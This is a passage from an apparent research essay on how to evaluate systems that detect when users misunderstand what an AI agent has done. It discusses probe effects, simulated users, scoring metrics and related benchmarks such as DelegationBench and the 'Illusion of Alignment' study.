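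Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening didn't improve as much. No strategy was best on every rating. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

An evaluation is more useful if it reports both the number of problems left uncorrected and the share that users correct. Suppose agents take 20 problematic actions with one design and 10 with another, and users correct half in each case. The second design leaves five problems uncorrected instead of 10, but its users are no better at noticing them. Researchers who counted only uncorrected problems could easily credit the improvement to better understanding.

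The three methods could give quite different results for the trip user. The user might describe the search for fares in detail without mentioning the refund terms, find those terms quickly when a question pointed to them, and still let the agent pay for a hotel. Hidden probes would also show what the user believed before anyone asked them to look.

### What could make the results misleading

Probes can make people more careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second round. Practice could explain part of the increase, but one participant said failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

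A cautious researcher would base the main result on each person's first probe, and could also leave some people unprobed until the end to see whether probes had changed how the others behaved. An ordinary task between probes might let people relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

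The order of conditions can cause similar problems. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbot risks, every participant had a period without warnings, then a period with them. Any change could have come from the warnings, different tasks or people's growing awareness that the researchers were studying risk. Randomizing the order makes these explanations easier to separate.

Badly worded probes create false gaps. Suppose 5% of the 900 users who understand answer wrongly because they misread the question. The study would record 145 gaps instead of 100. The detector would flag about 75 of them, so its measured sensitivity would be 51%, even though it finds 70% of the real gaps. Testing the questions first on people who have just read all the facts would reveal most of this problem.

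Simulated users cost less than human participants, but they may not get confused in the same way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people playing the same roles. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. The models tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed their approach without comment after an agent's mistake when a person would have objected.

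A simulated traveller can also see the whole conversation and never takes a break. Researchers can instruct it to believe that the fare is refundable, but it will then act as the model predicts a mistaken person would. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A detector developed on simulations could therefore make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Simulations are still a sensible way to find software faults before paying human participants.

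Exaggerated confusion is another poor substitute for real confusion. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system for recognising miscommunication from people's faces. It was 70% accurate on short videos of obvious confusion but did worse than its developers expected on real conversations with a robot. A confidently mistaken user would presumably be even harder to detect.

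Short studies can't show whether people will start ignoring alerts after a month. Researchers also make gaps in users' understanding common in these studies so that they have enough to analyse. If users had a gap at 1% of checkpoints in ordinary use, collecting 100 gaps would take about 10,000 checkpoints. A practical compromise is to run a short experiment with many gaps, then a longer trial that checks users' understanding at a small random sample of checkpoints.

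A detector can reward users for reciting answers. If the agent continues whenever someone types an expected answer, such as "£540, non-refundable", people will learn to type it. The detector will report fewer gaps, and its developers may believe that understanding has improved. Researchers should also test users on questions that the system never asks. If scores rise only on the system's own questions, people have learned how to get past the check.

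### The nearest benchmarks

No published benchmark appears to test directly whether a system can detect that a user misunderstands what an agent has done. Several cover part of the problem. AgentMonBench (Sun and colleagues) covers decisions that an agent should bring to the user's attention, and BASIS (Ruan and colleagues) covers false beliefs behind a user's request. Neither compares a detector's output with the answers of real users who have lost track of an agent's work.

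The closest method comes from research on human conversation. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) studies conversations that end with people appearing to agree but understanding the agreement differently. In its example, a manager tells an engineer to learn "Torch", meaning an old version of a programming tool, but the engineer studies its modern successor.

The detector reads the conversation and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If their answers differ, they may have a hidden disagreement. A language model wrote all 300 of the benchmark's test conversations, with disagreements planted in advance. Another model answers the questions in the role of each participant.

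Liu and colleagues score detectors by F1, which combines precision (`P`) and sensitivity (`R`, for recall):

`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

GPT-5.4 scored 32.2% when asked to list the disagreements directly and 49.5% when it wrote questions for the participants. All nine models the researchers compared scored higher when they wrote questions. A smaller model they trained for the task reached 51.8%. In 18 real meetings, it found an average of 2.89 disagreements that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced.

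These results support asking people what they believe instead of judging only from the conversation. The method should also be simpler with an agent, because one set of answers can come from the task record. For example, the airline's booking shows whether the fare is refundable, so only the user has to be asked.

Other work measures confusion that users express. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, trained a classifier to recognise messages in which people say an AI system's answer has confused them. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on labelled messages held out of its training, and the researchers applied it to more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. The classifier can't detect someone who thinks everything is clear, so it would miss the trip user.

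Some benchmarks test how the AI system behaves without measuring what the user understands. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores six kinds of behaviour, including whether a model corrects a false statement in a simulated user's message. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to shared understanding, but it measures whether a person and an AI system complete a puzzle and how they repair misunderstandings.

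The detection experiment could become a benchmark. With participants' consent, researchers could publish each log up to the checkpoint and keep the probe answers private. Developers would submit the probability that the user has misunderstood something and the fact they think the user has wrong, and the researchers would score both. *DelegationBench* uses 48 matched pairs that change one feature at a time, such as the stakes or whether an action is reversible, and this benchmark could choose its cases the same way. For example, two trip sessions could differ only in whether the agent's message mentioned the refund terms. Real users' answers would then show what difference the mention made.
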